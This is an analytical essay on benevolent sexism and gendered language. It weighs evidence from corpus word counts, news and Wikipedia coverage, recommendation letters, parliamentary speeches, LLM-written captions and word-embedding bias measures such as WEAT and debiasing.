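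Glick and Fiske had answered a similar objection in a 2011 commentary. According to Medical Xpress' *'Benevolent sexism' is not an oxymoron and has insidious consequences for women* (2011), they argue that affection can itself be a form of prejudice, and they point to the consequences of putting women on a pedestal. According to a reply in The Conversation, the problem is condescension and the idea that a person's sex should determine what they want from life. On this view, it matters little that women like the attitude or that men mean well. Holding a door for whoever comes next involves no belief about women, but the claim that "women should be protected by men" assumes that men are strong and women are weak.

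Gul and Kupfer's results also conflict less with the older research than they first appear to. Their participants judged whether a man would be patronising, while Barreto and Ellemers's participants judged whether people were sexist. A woman may well notice that a man talks down to her without thinking he is sexist.

Doubts about the items are harder to answer. *Stereotypical conceptions of women's roles in contemporary Kyrgyz society* (2026) reports that adults in Kyrgyzstan endorsed benevolent statements far more than hostile ones. It suggests that they may mean the benevolent statements as care or courtesy. The questionnaire can't distinguish someone who thinks women are helpless from someone who thinks everyone should look after their family. Barreto and Doyle add that the inventory's benevolent half works poorly with Latino and African American participants, and that researchers shouldn't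 use the inventory to compare heterosexual people with sexual minorities.

The parts of benevolent sexism may not belong under one label either. In one study that Barreto and Doyle cite, women who had experienced more protective paternalism had more self-doubt and lower self-esteem, while those who had more often heard that women have special virtues had less self-doubt and higher self-esteem. In Dardenne and colleagues' experiment, however, both kinds of remark lowered performance. A remark could flatter a woman in general and still distract her during a test, but favourable stereotypes may not all have the same effect.

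### Where praise of looks fits

The inventory has no statement that women are beautiful or should be, so a man could score 5 on every benevolent item without thinking about anyone's appearance. It therefore stretches the concept to call it benevolent sexism when text or a model links "woman" with "attractive". The link is favourable and can confine women to a limited role, but it doesn't include the claim that they are pure or need protection.

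Research links concern with looks to hostile sexism at least as closely as to benevolent sexism. Barreto and Doyle report that men who score higher on hostile sexism care more about attractiveness in a female partner. Research on sexual aggression has also linked hostile sexism, but not benevolent sexism, to objectification, which means treating a person mainly as a body for others to look at or use. Both forms are associated with support for beauty ideals. Studies have linked benevolent sexism to a preference for thin bodies, which researchers explained by fragility, and to a preference for large ones, which they explained by fertility. Neither finding gives the theory of benevolent sexism much support, because it can so easily be made to fit both.

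There is better evidence that benevolent sexism can make women think about their looks. In *Self-Subjugation Among Women* (2011), Calogero and Jost exposed people to sexist statements in passing. In their first experiment, benevolent statements, alone or combined with hostile ones, led women to pay more attention to how their bodies looked and to feel more ashamed of them. Hostile statements alone did not, and men showed no such effect. This doesn't show that a remark about appearance is itself benevolent sexism.

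Compliments on looks have mixed effects. In an experiment by Tiggemann and Boundy (2008), complimenting women on their appearance improved their mood but increased body shame among those who already tended to see themselves through others' eyes. It is less certain that such self-consciousness impairs thinking. *Can being objectified affect women's cognitive ability?* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which the expected harm to working memory may not have occurred. Calogero had reported a link between seeing oneself as an object and accepting gender inequality, but other researchers looked for it three times and did not find it.

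These studies concern how a woman is affected by hearing or reading something that applies to her. But most of the praise in a corpus is about someone else, such as an actress in a review or a character in a novel. Word counts are needed to find out how often writers mention women's looks compared with men's, and what else they mention about women and men.

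## Word counts in corpora: who is marked and how women are described

To test when writers mention a worker's gender, Ju and colleagues counted how often words such as "female" or "male" modified 37 job titles in 118.8 billion words from Reddit, written up to July 2019, and 3 billion words of English Wikipedia from April 2023. They found these cases with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. They took the share of women in each job from US labour statistics for 2023.

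They compared how often writers mention gender in a job with the share of women in it, and also with how lopsided the job is, whichever gender dominates. They measured lopsidedness as 1 − *H*, where *p* is the share of women and

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*H*, the entropy, is 1 when a job is evenly split and 0 when everyone in it has the same gender. Carpentry, with 3.5% women, has a lopsidedness of 0.78, and nursing, with 88% women, has 0.47. Ju and colleagues expected gender words to be more frequent for lopsided jobs if the surprise account is right, and for jobs held mostly by women if the male-default account is right.

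On Reddit, the share of women in a job correlated at 0.51 with mentions of either gender, 0.50 with mentions of "female" and 0.45 with mentions of "male". The share of women therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation between jobs in how often either gender is mentioned. On Wikipedia, the correlations were no higher than 0.20. The lopsidedness of a job's gender split had practically no correlation with mentions of gender in either corpus.

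This counts against the idea that surprise explains most gender words, but the test is too strict because a lopsided job has few surprising workers. Suppose writers mark each worker at a rate proportional to how surprising the worker's gender is, measured as −log₂ of that gender's share of the job. The overall rate for a job is then proportional to the sum of each gender's share times its surprise, which is *H*. Writers would therefore mention gender less often in lopsided jobs, not more. A correlation near zero doesn't fit this version of the account either, but it leaves open whether writers mark the exceptions in a job more readily than the rest.

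The counts that Ju and colleagues published for each job allow a more direct check. The table below shows the Reddit counts for two jobs, divided by the estimated number of times people mention women or men in those jobs. The estimates assume that the nurses and carpenters on Reddit have the same gender mix as those in the US workforce.

| Phrase | Count on Reddit | Estimated mentions of such workers | Share marked |
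|---|---|---|---|
| "male nurse" | 24,441 | 280,500 | 8.7% |
| "female nurse" | 11,889 | 2,074,900 | 0.6% |
| "female carpenter" | 315 | 9,800 | 3.2% |
| "male carpenter" | 454 | 269,100 | 0.2% |

In both jobs, writers mark the exception at least 15 times as often as the norm, as the surprise account predicts. But they also mark a female nurse more than three times as often as a male carpenter, as the male-default account predicts. Both accounts could be right, since surprise may affect which workers in a job get a gender word, and the share of women may affect how often writers mention gender. The Wikipedia counts for these two jobs have the same pattern, though they include only 43 marked carpenters.

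The raw counts also weaken the best-known example of reporting bias. "Male nurse" is only about twice as frequent as "female nurse" on Reddit, and on Wikipedia "female nurse" is more frequent, by 480 to 349. "Male carpenter" outnumbers "female carpenter" in both corpora because far more carpenters are men.

Some of the Reddit results may arise because writers mention gender in women's jobs when they are writing about sex. Ju and colleagues read 80 comment threads, 20 for each of the four types of phrase in the table. They judged 70% of those with phrases like "female nurse" to be offensive or inappropriate, against 40% of those with phrases like "male carpenter". Much of the material about women's jobs was derogatory or sexually explicit. This explanation is closer to the interest account than to the male-default one, but 20 threads of each type are too few to show how much of the correlation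 it explains.

The method has other limits. It counts only modifiers, so it misses "the nurse said he" and "a nurse and father of two". The labour statistics describe one country in one year, while the corpora cover many countries and, in Wikipedia's case, many centuries. The totals may also include words that don't refer to workers, such as "driver" meaning a piece of software.

### Women as the marked gender on Wikipedia

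Wikipedia's editors mark women in nearly every kind of job. "Female" is more frequent than "male" for 31 of the 37 titles. Averaged over the jobs, women make up 47% of the workforce but 73% of the marked workers. Most US writers are women (57%), yet "female writer" appears 3,770 times on Wikipedia and "male writer" only 717 times. This fits the idea that the plain word means a man, but it also fits the surprise account if the editors are thinking of earlier centuries, when most published writers were men.

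Ju and colleagues also had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrite Wikipedia, giving it the title and first 256 words of each article and asking for at least 700 words. The new version contains the phrase "female writer" 11,335 times and "male writer" 323 times. It also uses the word "writer" nearly three times as often as the original. As a share of all mentions of "writer", the model marked women at about the same rate as the original (0.91%, compared with 0.86%) but marked men much less often (0.03%, compared with 0.16%).

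### Who gets written about

Writers also choose whom to write about. On 6 May 2025, teams in 94 countries reviewed 30,049 news stories featuring 58,563 people (Global Media Monitoring Project, *Who Makes the News?*, 2025). The project's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025) reports that women were 26% of the people in print and broadcast news. That share was nine points higher than in 1995, but only two of those points were gained in the second half of the period. It was about 40% in North America and 19% in Asia and the Middle East.

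One day is a small sample, and the major story that day was the choice of a new pope. Only men can hold that office, so coverage of it reflects an existing inequality. The omissions are better evidence of reporting bias. In stories about gender-based violence, journalists left out the occupation of 31% of the women but only 16% of the men. These stories were less than 2% of the total, but if other news has the same gap, a language model would learn less about women's jobs than men's, even from stories that feature women and men equally.

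Women's share of Wikipedia biographies is smaller than their share of news coverage. On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of English-language Wikipedia biographies were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write articles about women. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone* gives the share as about 15.5% when the group started in 2015.

These totals are a poor measure of how editors behave now, because they depend on who could become famous in the past. A fairer test compares men and women in the same profession. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of US research universities. The women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, but 25% more likely in 2024. Their biographies also tended to be longer. Women in Red members had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies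 created since 2015, so their campaign probably explains much of the change. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany found a similar advantage for women in science and technology, but no difference in other fields.

The change also reverses the finding in *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) that the women on Wikipedia were more notable than the men, which suggested that women had to achieve more to get an article. Among the biologists with biographies, the women had fewer publications and citations than the men and had started publishing more recently.

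*It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015) found that many language editions of Wikipedia covered women well but portrayed them very differently from men. *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2017) summarizes a finding that articles about women mention romantic relationships and family much more often than articles about men do. It also summarizes another study, which found that the words most associated with men were about sport, while those most associated with women were about the arts, gender and family.

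Famous men have families too, so this looks like reporting bias, with editors mentioning a husband where they would have left out a wife. But marriage also decided more for many women in the past, including whether they could keep a job or own property, so an article may mention a woman's marriage because it mattered more in her life than it would have in a man's. Topic counts can't distinguish between these two explanations.

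The 2016 study also found that editors tended to use abstract terms for the good qualities of men and the bad qualities of women. "She is brilliant" is more abstract than "she solved the equation", and it suggests a lasting trait instead of a single success. Counting favourable words would not reveal this difference, because men and women might receive equally many.

### Adjectives in books

The largest study of descriptions covers 3.5 million digitised books with 11 billion words. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) collected about 37 million pairs of a noun for a person and an adjective that describes it, and 55 million pairs of nouns and verbs.

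Nouns for men appear 62.7 million times in their data and nouns for women 30.2 million times. Most of the gap comes from "man", which appears 39.9 million times, compared with 11.5 million for "woman". Some uses of "man" presumably refer to people in general. "Boy" and "girl" are equally frequent, as are "father" and "mother". "Wife" is nearly twice as frequent as "husband", and "son" is twice as frequent as "daughter".

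To find the adjectives that go with each gender, Hoyle and colleagues used a model in which the probability of an adjective depends on the noun and on whether the adjective is positive, negative or neutral in sentiment:

$$p(\text{adjective}\mid\text{sentiment},\text{noun})\propto\exp\left(m+f\cdot\eta\right)$$

Here *m* reflects how common the adjective is in general. *f* lists the noun's features, such as whether it is male or female and singular or plural, and *η* gives the adjective a bonus for each feature. An adjective ranks high on the list of positive words for women if it has a large bonus for female nouns when the sentiment is positive. Without the sentiment and the other features, the ranking would be the same as a ranking by PMI. The books have no sentiment labels, so the model infers the sentiment using a dictionary that rates words.

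The positive adjectives most typical of women include "beautiful", "lovely", "chaste", "gorgeous" and "fertile". Those most typical of men include "just", "sound", "righteous", "rational" and "brave". Positive adjectives for women were more often about the body than those for men, a statistically significant difference. Overall sentiment did not differ significantly.

So the books do not show the women-are-wonderful effect, at least overall, but their writers do praise women and men for different things. That difference only partly matches benevolent sexism. "Chaste" fits the idea that women are purer, but most of the moral praise on the lists goes to men, who are called "honorable", "sinless" and "righteous". Hoyle and colleagues combined books from many periods, so old religious and political writing may have shaped the lists. The lists can't be used to tell whether recent authors write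 the same way.

A list like this ranks words by how much more often writers use them for women than for men, so the top words may not be the ones writers use most. Suppose writers call 5% of women and 4% of men "good", and 1% of women and 0.1% of men "gorgeous". "Gorgeous" would rank far above "good" on the women's list because it is ten times as frequent for women as for men, even though writers would call women "good" five times as often as "gorgeous".

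### Celebrities and professors

Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, studied two sets of more recent text: 15,917 articles from *People*, *UsWeekly* and *E!News*, two-thirds of them about women, and 283,973 student reviews of computer science professors, 72% of them about men. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns, then balanced the data by randomly dropping texts about the more common gender. They counted a word as associated with women if it appeared in the texts about women more often than chance could plausibly explain.

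More than 500 words in the celebrity news and more than 200 in the reviews passed this test. When these words were grouped by meaning, all 25 about clothing in the celebrity news were associated with women, while 16 of the 20 about films were associated with men. In the reviews, all 13 words about messages and replies were associated with women, and eight of the nine about course content were associated with men.

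| Text | Words associated with women | Words associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity news (nouns) | husband, wedding, gown, pregnancy, hair | movie, president, wife, director, misconduct |
| Reviews of professors (verbs) | respond, email, help, love, communicate | teach, know, challenge, solve, ramble |
| Reviews of professors (adjectives) | kind, caring, rude, mean, beautiful | knowledgeable, brilliant, arrogant, challenging, practical |

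Chang and McKeown conclude that students praise women for being communicative and personal, and men for being knowledgeable. But the list of words for women includes "rude" and "mean" as well as "kind" and "caring". Students seem to write more about whether a woman is nice. This differs from benevolent sexism because it produces complaints as well as compliments.

Even words that sound favourable may be used in criticism. A student who writes that a professor "never responds to email" adds to the count for "respond". The reviews came with ratings that could help separate praise from criticism, but Chang and McKeown left that for later work. In the celebrity news, many of the words are neither favourable nor unfavourable. "Hair" and "photo" reflect what magazines cover, and "misconduct" is probably on the men's list because magazines were reporting accusations against men.

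### Letters of recommendation

The writer of a recommendation letter is supposed to judge ability, so a difference in how men and women are described matters more there than in a magazine. Researchers usually count agentic words such as "assertive", which present someone as taking charge, and communal words such as "caring". Some also compare "standout" words such as "superb" with "grindstone" words such as "conscientious", as *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* explains.

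A much-cited study by Trix and Psenka found large differences between letters of recommendation for men and women. According to *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, "successful" appeared in 7% of letters for men and 3% of letters for women, and "accomplishment" or "achievement" appeared in 13% for men and 3% for women. "Compassionate" was typical of the letters for women.

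Other studies have found much smaller differences, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative*, about applicants in emergency medicine, letters for women used slightly more social words than letters for men, but also slightly more ability words, and 14 other categories of words showed no difference. An earlier study by the same group had found gaps of about one word per letter. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* compared 192 letters for men and 239 for women applying to train in neurology, and found no significant gender differences in its main analysis. When it divided the letters by the writer's rank, full professors used more gendered language for men than for women, but this is weak evidence because it is one result among many comparisons.

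Differences between letters may also reflect differences between the applicants. *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* covers 1,707 letters, which averaged 518 words for men and 492 for women. But the men had also scored higher on exams during their training, at the 61st percentile on average against the 51st for women, so their letter writers may have had more to praise. In *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants*, the men and women had similar grades and exam scores. Their letters differed on measures that have little to do with ability, such as leisure words and how "authentic" the style seemed.

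Medical letters therefore give only mixed support to the idea that people write about women as warm and men as able. The habit may have weakened since Trix and Psenka's study, or it may have been stronger in the letters they studied. The word lists are also crude. Cryan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes*, trace the standard lists to a 1974 survey of psychology students. Their modern list, with scores for more than 10,000 words, was still clearly worse at recognising stereotyped articles than a version of BERT they trained on whole passages.

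### Hostile and benevolent sexism in Parliament

Word lists are especially unsuitable for benevolent sexism, because a compliment is usually sexist because of the claim around it. Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, instead labelled whole speeches using Glick and Fiske's theory. They searched House of Commons records from 1803 to 2005 for words about women and voting, and found 6,531 speeches. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether each speaker supported women's political rights. It discarded 55% of the speeches as irrelevant and marked the remaining 2,942 for hostile sexism, benevolent sexism, both or neither. It had to quote a passage to justify each mark.

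The model found sexism in 886 speeches, or 30%. Of these, 706 contained benevolent sexism and 392 contained hostile sexism, including 212 that contained both. The table shows the rounded percentages for each side.

| Speaker's position | Speeches | Neither | Hostile only | Benevolent only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For women's rights | 2,167 | 79% | 2% | 17% | 2% |
| Against | 570 | 46% | 20% | 11% | 24% |
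| Mixed | 205 | 43% | 8% | 29% | 20% |

Opponents of women's rights were sexist more often than supporters, and their sexism was usually hostile. Henry Labouchere, for example, called women "nervous, emotional" in 1905. When supporters were sexist, their sexism was nearly always benevolent. Ian Paisley, welcoming a female Speaker in 1992, praised women for "a tenderness that some males do not have". So text supporting women's equality can still portray women as naturally gentle, and removing all the speeches against women's rights would leave much of the benevolent sexism in place.

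The labels are less certain than the table suggests. Two researchers independently labelled 300 of the speeches and often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism. After they resolved their disagreements, the model's kappa with the agreed labels was 0.54 for hostile sexism and 0.46 for benevolent sexism. When the model marked a speech as sexist, it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the speeches the researchers had marked. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

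The contrast between speeches for and against women's rights is more reliable than the rates of sexism. Using only their own labels, Khursheed and colleagues found sexism in 23 of 30 speeches against women's rights and 36 of 96 in favour. Hostility appeared in 21 of the 23 sexist speeches against, while 33 of the 36 in favour contained only benevolent sexism.

Among the speeches the model marked as sexist, the hostile share fell from 60% in 1870–1899 to 27–30% after 1929. The benevolent share stayed between 74% and 83% throughout. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that open hostility became less acceptable, while benevolent sexism survived because it is harder to notice.

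However, the fall in the hostile share mostly reflects that opponents lost the argument and stopped making it, and it gives little reason to think that either side became politer. Opponents, who were the hostile side, made 35% of the relevant speeches in 1870–1899 but only 6% after 1950. If each side had kept its average habits for the whole two centuries, this change alone would have lowered the hostile share from about 56% to about 29%, which is nearly the whole observed fall. The result covers only speeches about women's political rights, and MPs may have spoken about women differently in debates on wages or divorce.

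### Text written to order

Researchers can get closer to a writer's own assumptions by asking people to invent something, because in most text a writer who describes a woman's clothes may just be reporting what she wore. Bowman and colleagues collected invented text in 2015 for the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which researchers use to train programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave online workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The workers had to make up any new details.

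Rudinger and colleagues (2017) used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find which of the words that people introduced were associated with gender, race and age. They concluded that asking people to write in this way amplifies stereotypes. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave nearly the same instructions to three language models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, using a third of the original training captions. The table gives some of the words with the highest PMI, excluding any already in the original caption.

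| Writer | With "woman" or "women" | With "man" or "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers | mascara, knitting, cakes, yoga | surfs, tractor, wrestling, chess |
| GPT-4 | bikini, oven, baking, shopping | mowing, suit, football, gym |
| Llama 2 | makeup, nails, knitting, tea | shaving, golf, guitar, football |
| Mistral | cradling, baby, sewing, groceries | diving, boxing, fighting, basketball |

The machine-written captions contain much the same stereotypes as the human ones. They associate women with appearance, housework and leisure, and men with sport, work and fighting. Few of these words are compliments, so the captions differ in what they describe women and men doing, not in how much they praise them. However, Llama 2 and Mistral linked "woman" with "scientist" in their true captions, and GPT-4 linked it with "businesswoman" in captions that might be true.

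More of the associations in the machine-written text are also statistically significant. Of the 40 top words for "man", "men", "woman" and "women", 26 passed a significance test in GPT-4's captions, compared with 9 in the human ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 is more stereotyped, because repetition gives its words the large counts needed to pass the test. The language models repeat themselves a great deal, and GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. In the human captions, none of the ten top words for "man" passed. One of them, "tractor", may be on the list because a handful of workers happened to write it, since a word needed only three appearances with "man" to qualify and PMI favours rare words.

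The similarity also doesn't show where the models got their associations. The models rarely repeated the workers' wording, so they had not simply memorised the dataset, but they could have learned the same stereotypes from almost any text. Proebsting and Poliak wanted to include models with public training data, to check whether it contained SNLI, but those models' captions were too inaccurate.

The false captions are harder to interpret. When the original caption mentioned women, GPT-4's false captions tended to include "suits", "meeting" and "business", and Llama 2's tended to include "football". The models may have treated a business meeting as something women would not be doing. But replacing the women with men can also make a caption false, and both models' false captions tended to include "men", so "suits" might describe the men.

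Even when workers invent details in captions, they may not be misrepresenting the world. More women than men wear lipstick, so a worker who adds it to a caption about a woman may be making a reasonable guess. To show exaggeration, researchers would have to compare how often captions mention women's lipstick with how often women in such scenes actually wear it. They could check clothes and activities against the original photographs, but photographs can't show who is kind or competent.

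## Word embeddings: what they recover and what they distort

An embedding can place "nurse" nearer to "woman" than to "man" even where "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse", because it reflects all the words that occur near "nurse". In the Reddit comments that Ju and colleagues counted, "male" came before only about 1% of mentions of "nurse". In the other 99%, nearby words such as pronouns, names and "mother" presumably indicate a woman most of the time.

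Reporting bias may still affect where the word "male" falls in an embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" falls on the female side of the Google News embedding, though less far than "female" does. They guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" and "male escort" were the reason. If they are right, writers who specify "male" for men in jobs associated with women have shifted that word towards the female side but hardly moved "nurse".

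Word embeddings match human gender stereotypes more closely when measured with some pairs of gender words than with others. Bolukbasi and colleagues paid online workers to list words they considered stereotypically female or male, such as "sewing" and "football", and kept the 50 most common suggestions for each gender. They then counted how many of these words lay closer to the expected member of a gender pair. The share was 89% for "she" and "he", 91% for "daughter" and "son", and 75% for "female" and "male", the lowest of ten pairs. Writers use "female" and "male" to mark exceptions to stereotypes, so reporting bias could explain the low figure, but so could the frequent use of both words in text about animals and medicine.

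### Measuring gender in an embedding

Subtracting the embedding of "he" from that of "she" removes most of what the two words share and leaves a gender direction. Take an invented embedding with only two numbers per word, in which "she" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). The difference between the pronouns is (1.2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A word's gender score is its cosine with this direction, *g*:

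$$\cos(\text{nurse},g)=0.28\times 1+0.96\times 0=0.28$$

"Nurse" is similar to both pronouns, with a cosine of 0.94 with "she" and 0.60 with "he". The positive score reflects the difference between the two cosines.

A single pair of words can be misleading, because "man" also means humanity and appears in "oh man!". Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between the word vectors in ten pairs and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They used this as the gender direction, *g*. They defined an embedding's direct bias as the average absolute cosine between *g* and words that ought to be neutral. For 327 occupations it was 0.08. Random 300-dimensional vectors would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation has only a slight gender association, and the well-known examples are extreme cases.

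The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares whole sets of words. Aylin Caliskan and two co-authors introduced it in 2017 and modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. Let *X* and *Y* be sets of women's and men's words, and let *A* and *B* be sets of words for, say, home and work. Each gender word *w* gets a score for how much closer it lies to home than to work:

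$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The test then compares the average scores of the two genders and divides by the spread of all the scores:

$$D=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Here is an invented case with two words for each gender.

| Word | Average cosine with home words | Average cosine with work words | Score |
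|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| her | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| he | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| him | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The women's words average 0.10 and the men's words average 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.065, so *D* is about 1.5. By the usual conventions, anything above 0.8 is large. If every score were a tenth of its size, *D* would still be 1.5, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large WEAT result therefore means that the gender words separate cleanly, even if the distances are small.

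Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, ran the test on seven corpora totalling more than 65 million words, including children's speech, parents' speech to children, telephone calls, old books and film and television scripts. They checked significance by shuffling the gender words 1,000 times and counting how often the shuffled words gave as large a result. In all seven corpora combined, words for women lay closer to home than to work, relative to words for men (*D* = 0.76). Women were also associated with reading over maths (0.55) and with arts over science (0.44).

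The association was strongest in telephone calls between adults, averaging 1.02 over all the stereotypes tested, and weak and not significant in film and television scripts (about 0.3). In parents' speech to small children, the link between women and home disappeared (−0.13). Most of that speech came from mothers talking at home, where "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon" are ordinary remarks. The parents could have held typical views about gender and still produced this result, because they were talking about a part of life in which mothers leave for work and fathers come back from it.

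### The Google News embedding

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations in the Google News embedding by their position between "she" and "he". The most female were "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist", "librarian" and "socialite". The most male were "maestro", "skipper", "protege", "philosopher" and "captain". Ten online workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female or male, and their ratings correlated moderately with the embedding's ranking (rank correlation 0.51).

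The study is better known for its analogies. The program looked for pairs of words whose difference runs parallel to the difference between "she" and "he":

$$S(x,y)=\cos(\overrightarrow{she}-\overrightarrow{he},\;\vec{x}-\vec{y})\quad\text{if }\|\vec{x}-\vec{y}\|\le 1$$

Word pairs farther apart than a set limit score zero, which keeps the two words in each pair related in meaning. Of the 150 highest-scoring pairs, at least half of the ten raters called 72 appropriate (such as "queen" and "king") and 29 stereotyped (such as "nurse" and "surgeon"). Several pairs concern looks or praise.

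| Paired with "she" | Paired with "he" | Raters who saw a stereotype (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| blond | burly | 8 |
| adorable | goofy | 8 |
| petite | lanky | 7 |
| lovely | brilliant | 4 |
| gorgeous | magnificent | 4 |
| beautiful | majestic | 3 |
| wonderful | great | 1 |

"Lovely" and "brilliant" are both compliments, and the pair comes close to the stereotype of pleasant women and able men that psychologists find in surveys. Yet most raters saw no stereotype in it. This fits Barreto and Ellemers's finding that people are slow to see sexism in friendly remarks, but the raters may also have been confused, since none thought the pair made sense as an analogy.

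Researchers have heavily criticized the analogies. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", a program usually takes the numbers for "doctor", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and returns the nearest word. The nearest word is very often "doctor" itself, as Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix, so the standard method excludes any word in the question from the possible answers. The program may therefore return "nurse" even if "doctor" was much closer. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, argue that the way researchers have used analogies exaggerated some biases, which may not exist, and perhaps hid others. They accept that embeddings contain human biases but think analogies are probably the wrong tool for finding them.

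The search for pairs avoids the problem of the fixed question, but it reports only the 150 contrasts in the vocabulary that look most like "she" and "he". The 29 stereotyped pairs among them show that such contrasts exist, but not how common stereotypes are among the other 26,000 or so words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. For each word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the part that lies along the gender direction and rescaled the rest to length 1:

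$$\vec{w}\,'=\frac{\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\|\vec{w}-(\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

In the two-number example, "nurse" becomes (0, 1), and its cosine with both "she" and "he" is 0.8. The researchers also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that neutral words were equally close to both. After these changes, raters found stereotypes in 6% of the embedding's top 150 pairs, down from 19%, and the embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

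In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two methods for removing gender bias from embeddings and concluded that they mostly hide it. Even after "nurse" and "receptionist" are given a gender score of zero, they can still lie close to each other and far from "captain", because the method barely changes the rest of their numbers. Anyone who knows that one word in a cluster is stereotypically female can guess that the others are too. Bolukbasi and colleagues were aware of such indirect links. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". After the correction, "receptionist" ranked lower among the words associated with "softball", but they had no good measure of indirect bias for testing the method.

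The gender direction is a useful measure, but it doesn't capture everything an embedding holds about gender. Much of the rest is second-order association. Words for women's jobs resemble one another because writers use them in similar contexts, and the resemblance remains even after the pronouns are removed.

### Pleasant words, looks and control

We can learn little about benevolent sexism from occupations. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) examined the whole vocabulary of two embeddings trained on web pages, GloVe (840 billion words, up to 2014) and fastText (600 billion words, from 2017). They used a single-word version of the WEAT, which takes a word's average cosine similarity with eight words for women, subtracts its average with eight words for men, and divides the difference by the spread of all sixteen cosines.

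They compared these scores with human ratings of about 20,000 words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how much activity it suggests) and dominance (how much control). In the table, a positive correlation means that words closer to women have higher ratings.

| Embedding and words | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all rated words | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| GloVe, strongly gendered words | 0.17 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
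| fastText, all rated words | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| fastText, strongly gendered words | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

Words associated with women are more pleasant, and words associated with men suggest more activity and control. But all of the correlations are small. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation, and even 0.28 accounts for only 8%. Which difference is larger also depends on which of the two embeddings is used.

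Caliskan and colleagues' own list of topics casts doubt on their view that the result for valence supports the women-are-wonderful effect. They took the 1,000 most frequent words with at least a medium association with women and sorted them into eleven groups by similarity. One group concerns beauty and contains "attractive", "delicate", "charming", "princess" and "wonderful". Others concern fashion, cooking, celebrities, luxury, and health and relationships, and two consist of pornographic terms and sexual swear words. The men's groups include engineering, large technology companies, sport, religion and war. The women-are-wonderful effect concerns character, but none of the women's groups does, and many of the pleasant words are for things, such as "flowers", "jewelry" and "wedding".

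Other tests of pleasantness give mixed results. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared male and female first names with lists of words for positive and negative emotions and found no clear difference. Charlesworth and colleagues found that words for women lay closer to "good" and words for men closer to "bad" (*D* = 0.53). But their list of bad words includes "murder", "torture", "killer", "kill" and "abuse", and writers associate violence with men for reasons that have little to do with admiring women. When the researchers measured the two associations separately, the link between men and bad words was about as strong as the link between women and good ones.

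Their study of personality traits is closer to what the theory of benevolent sexism describes. They scored 170 traits, averaging each with five synonyms to reduce the effect of double meanings such as "frank" and "Frank". The most female traits included "pleasant", "affectionate", "gentle", "shy", "patient" and "worried". The most male were "strong", "serious", "frank", "stable" and "independent". The female traits combine warmth and weakness, much as Glick and Fiske would expect. Most traits were not individually significant, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of any one trait.

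In the published version of *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) followed such adjectives through the twentieth century with a separate embedding for each decade of American text. These were some of the adjectives closest to women:

| 1910 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| charming | delicate | maternal |
| placid | sweet | caring |
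| delicate | childish | emotional |
| sweet | soft | protective |
| sentimental | agreeable | attractive |

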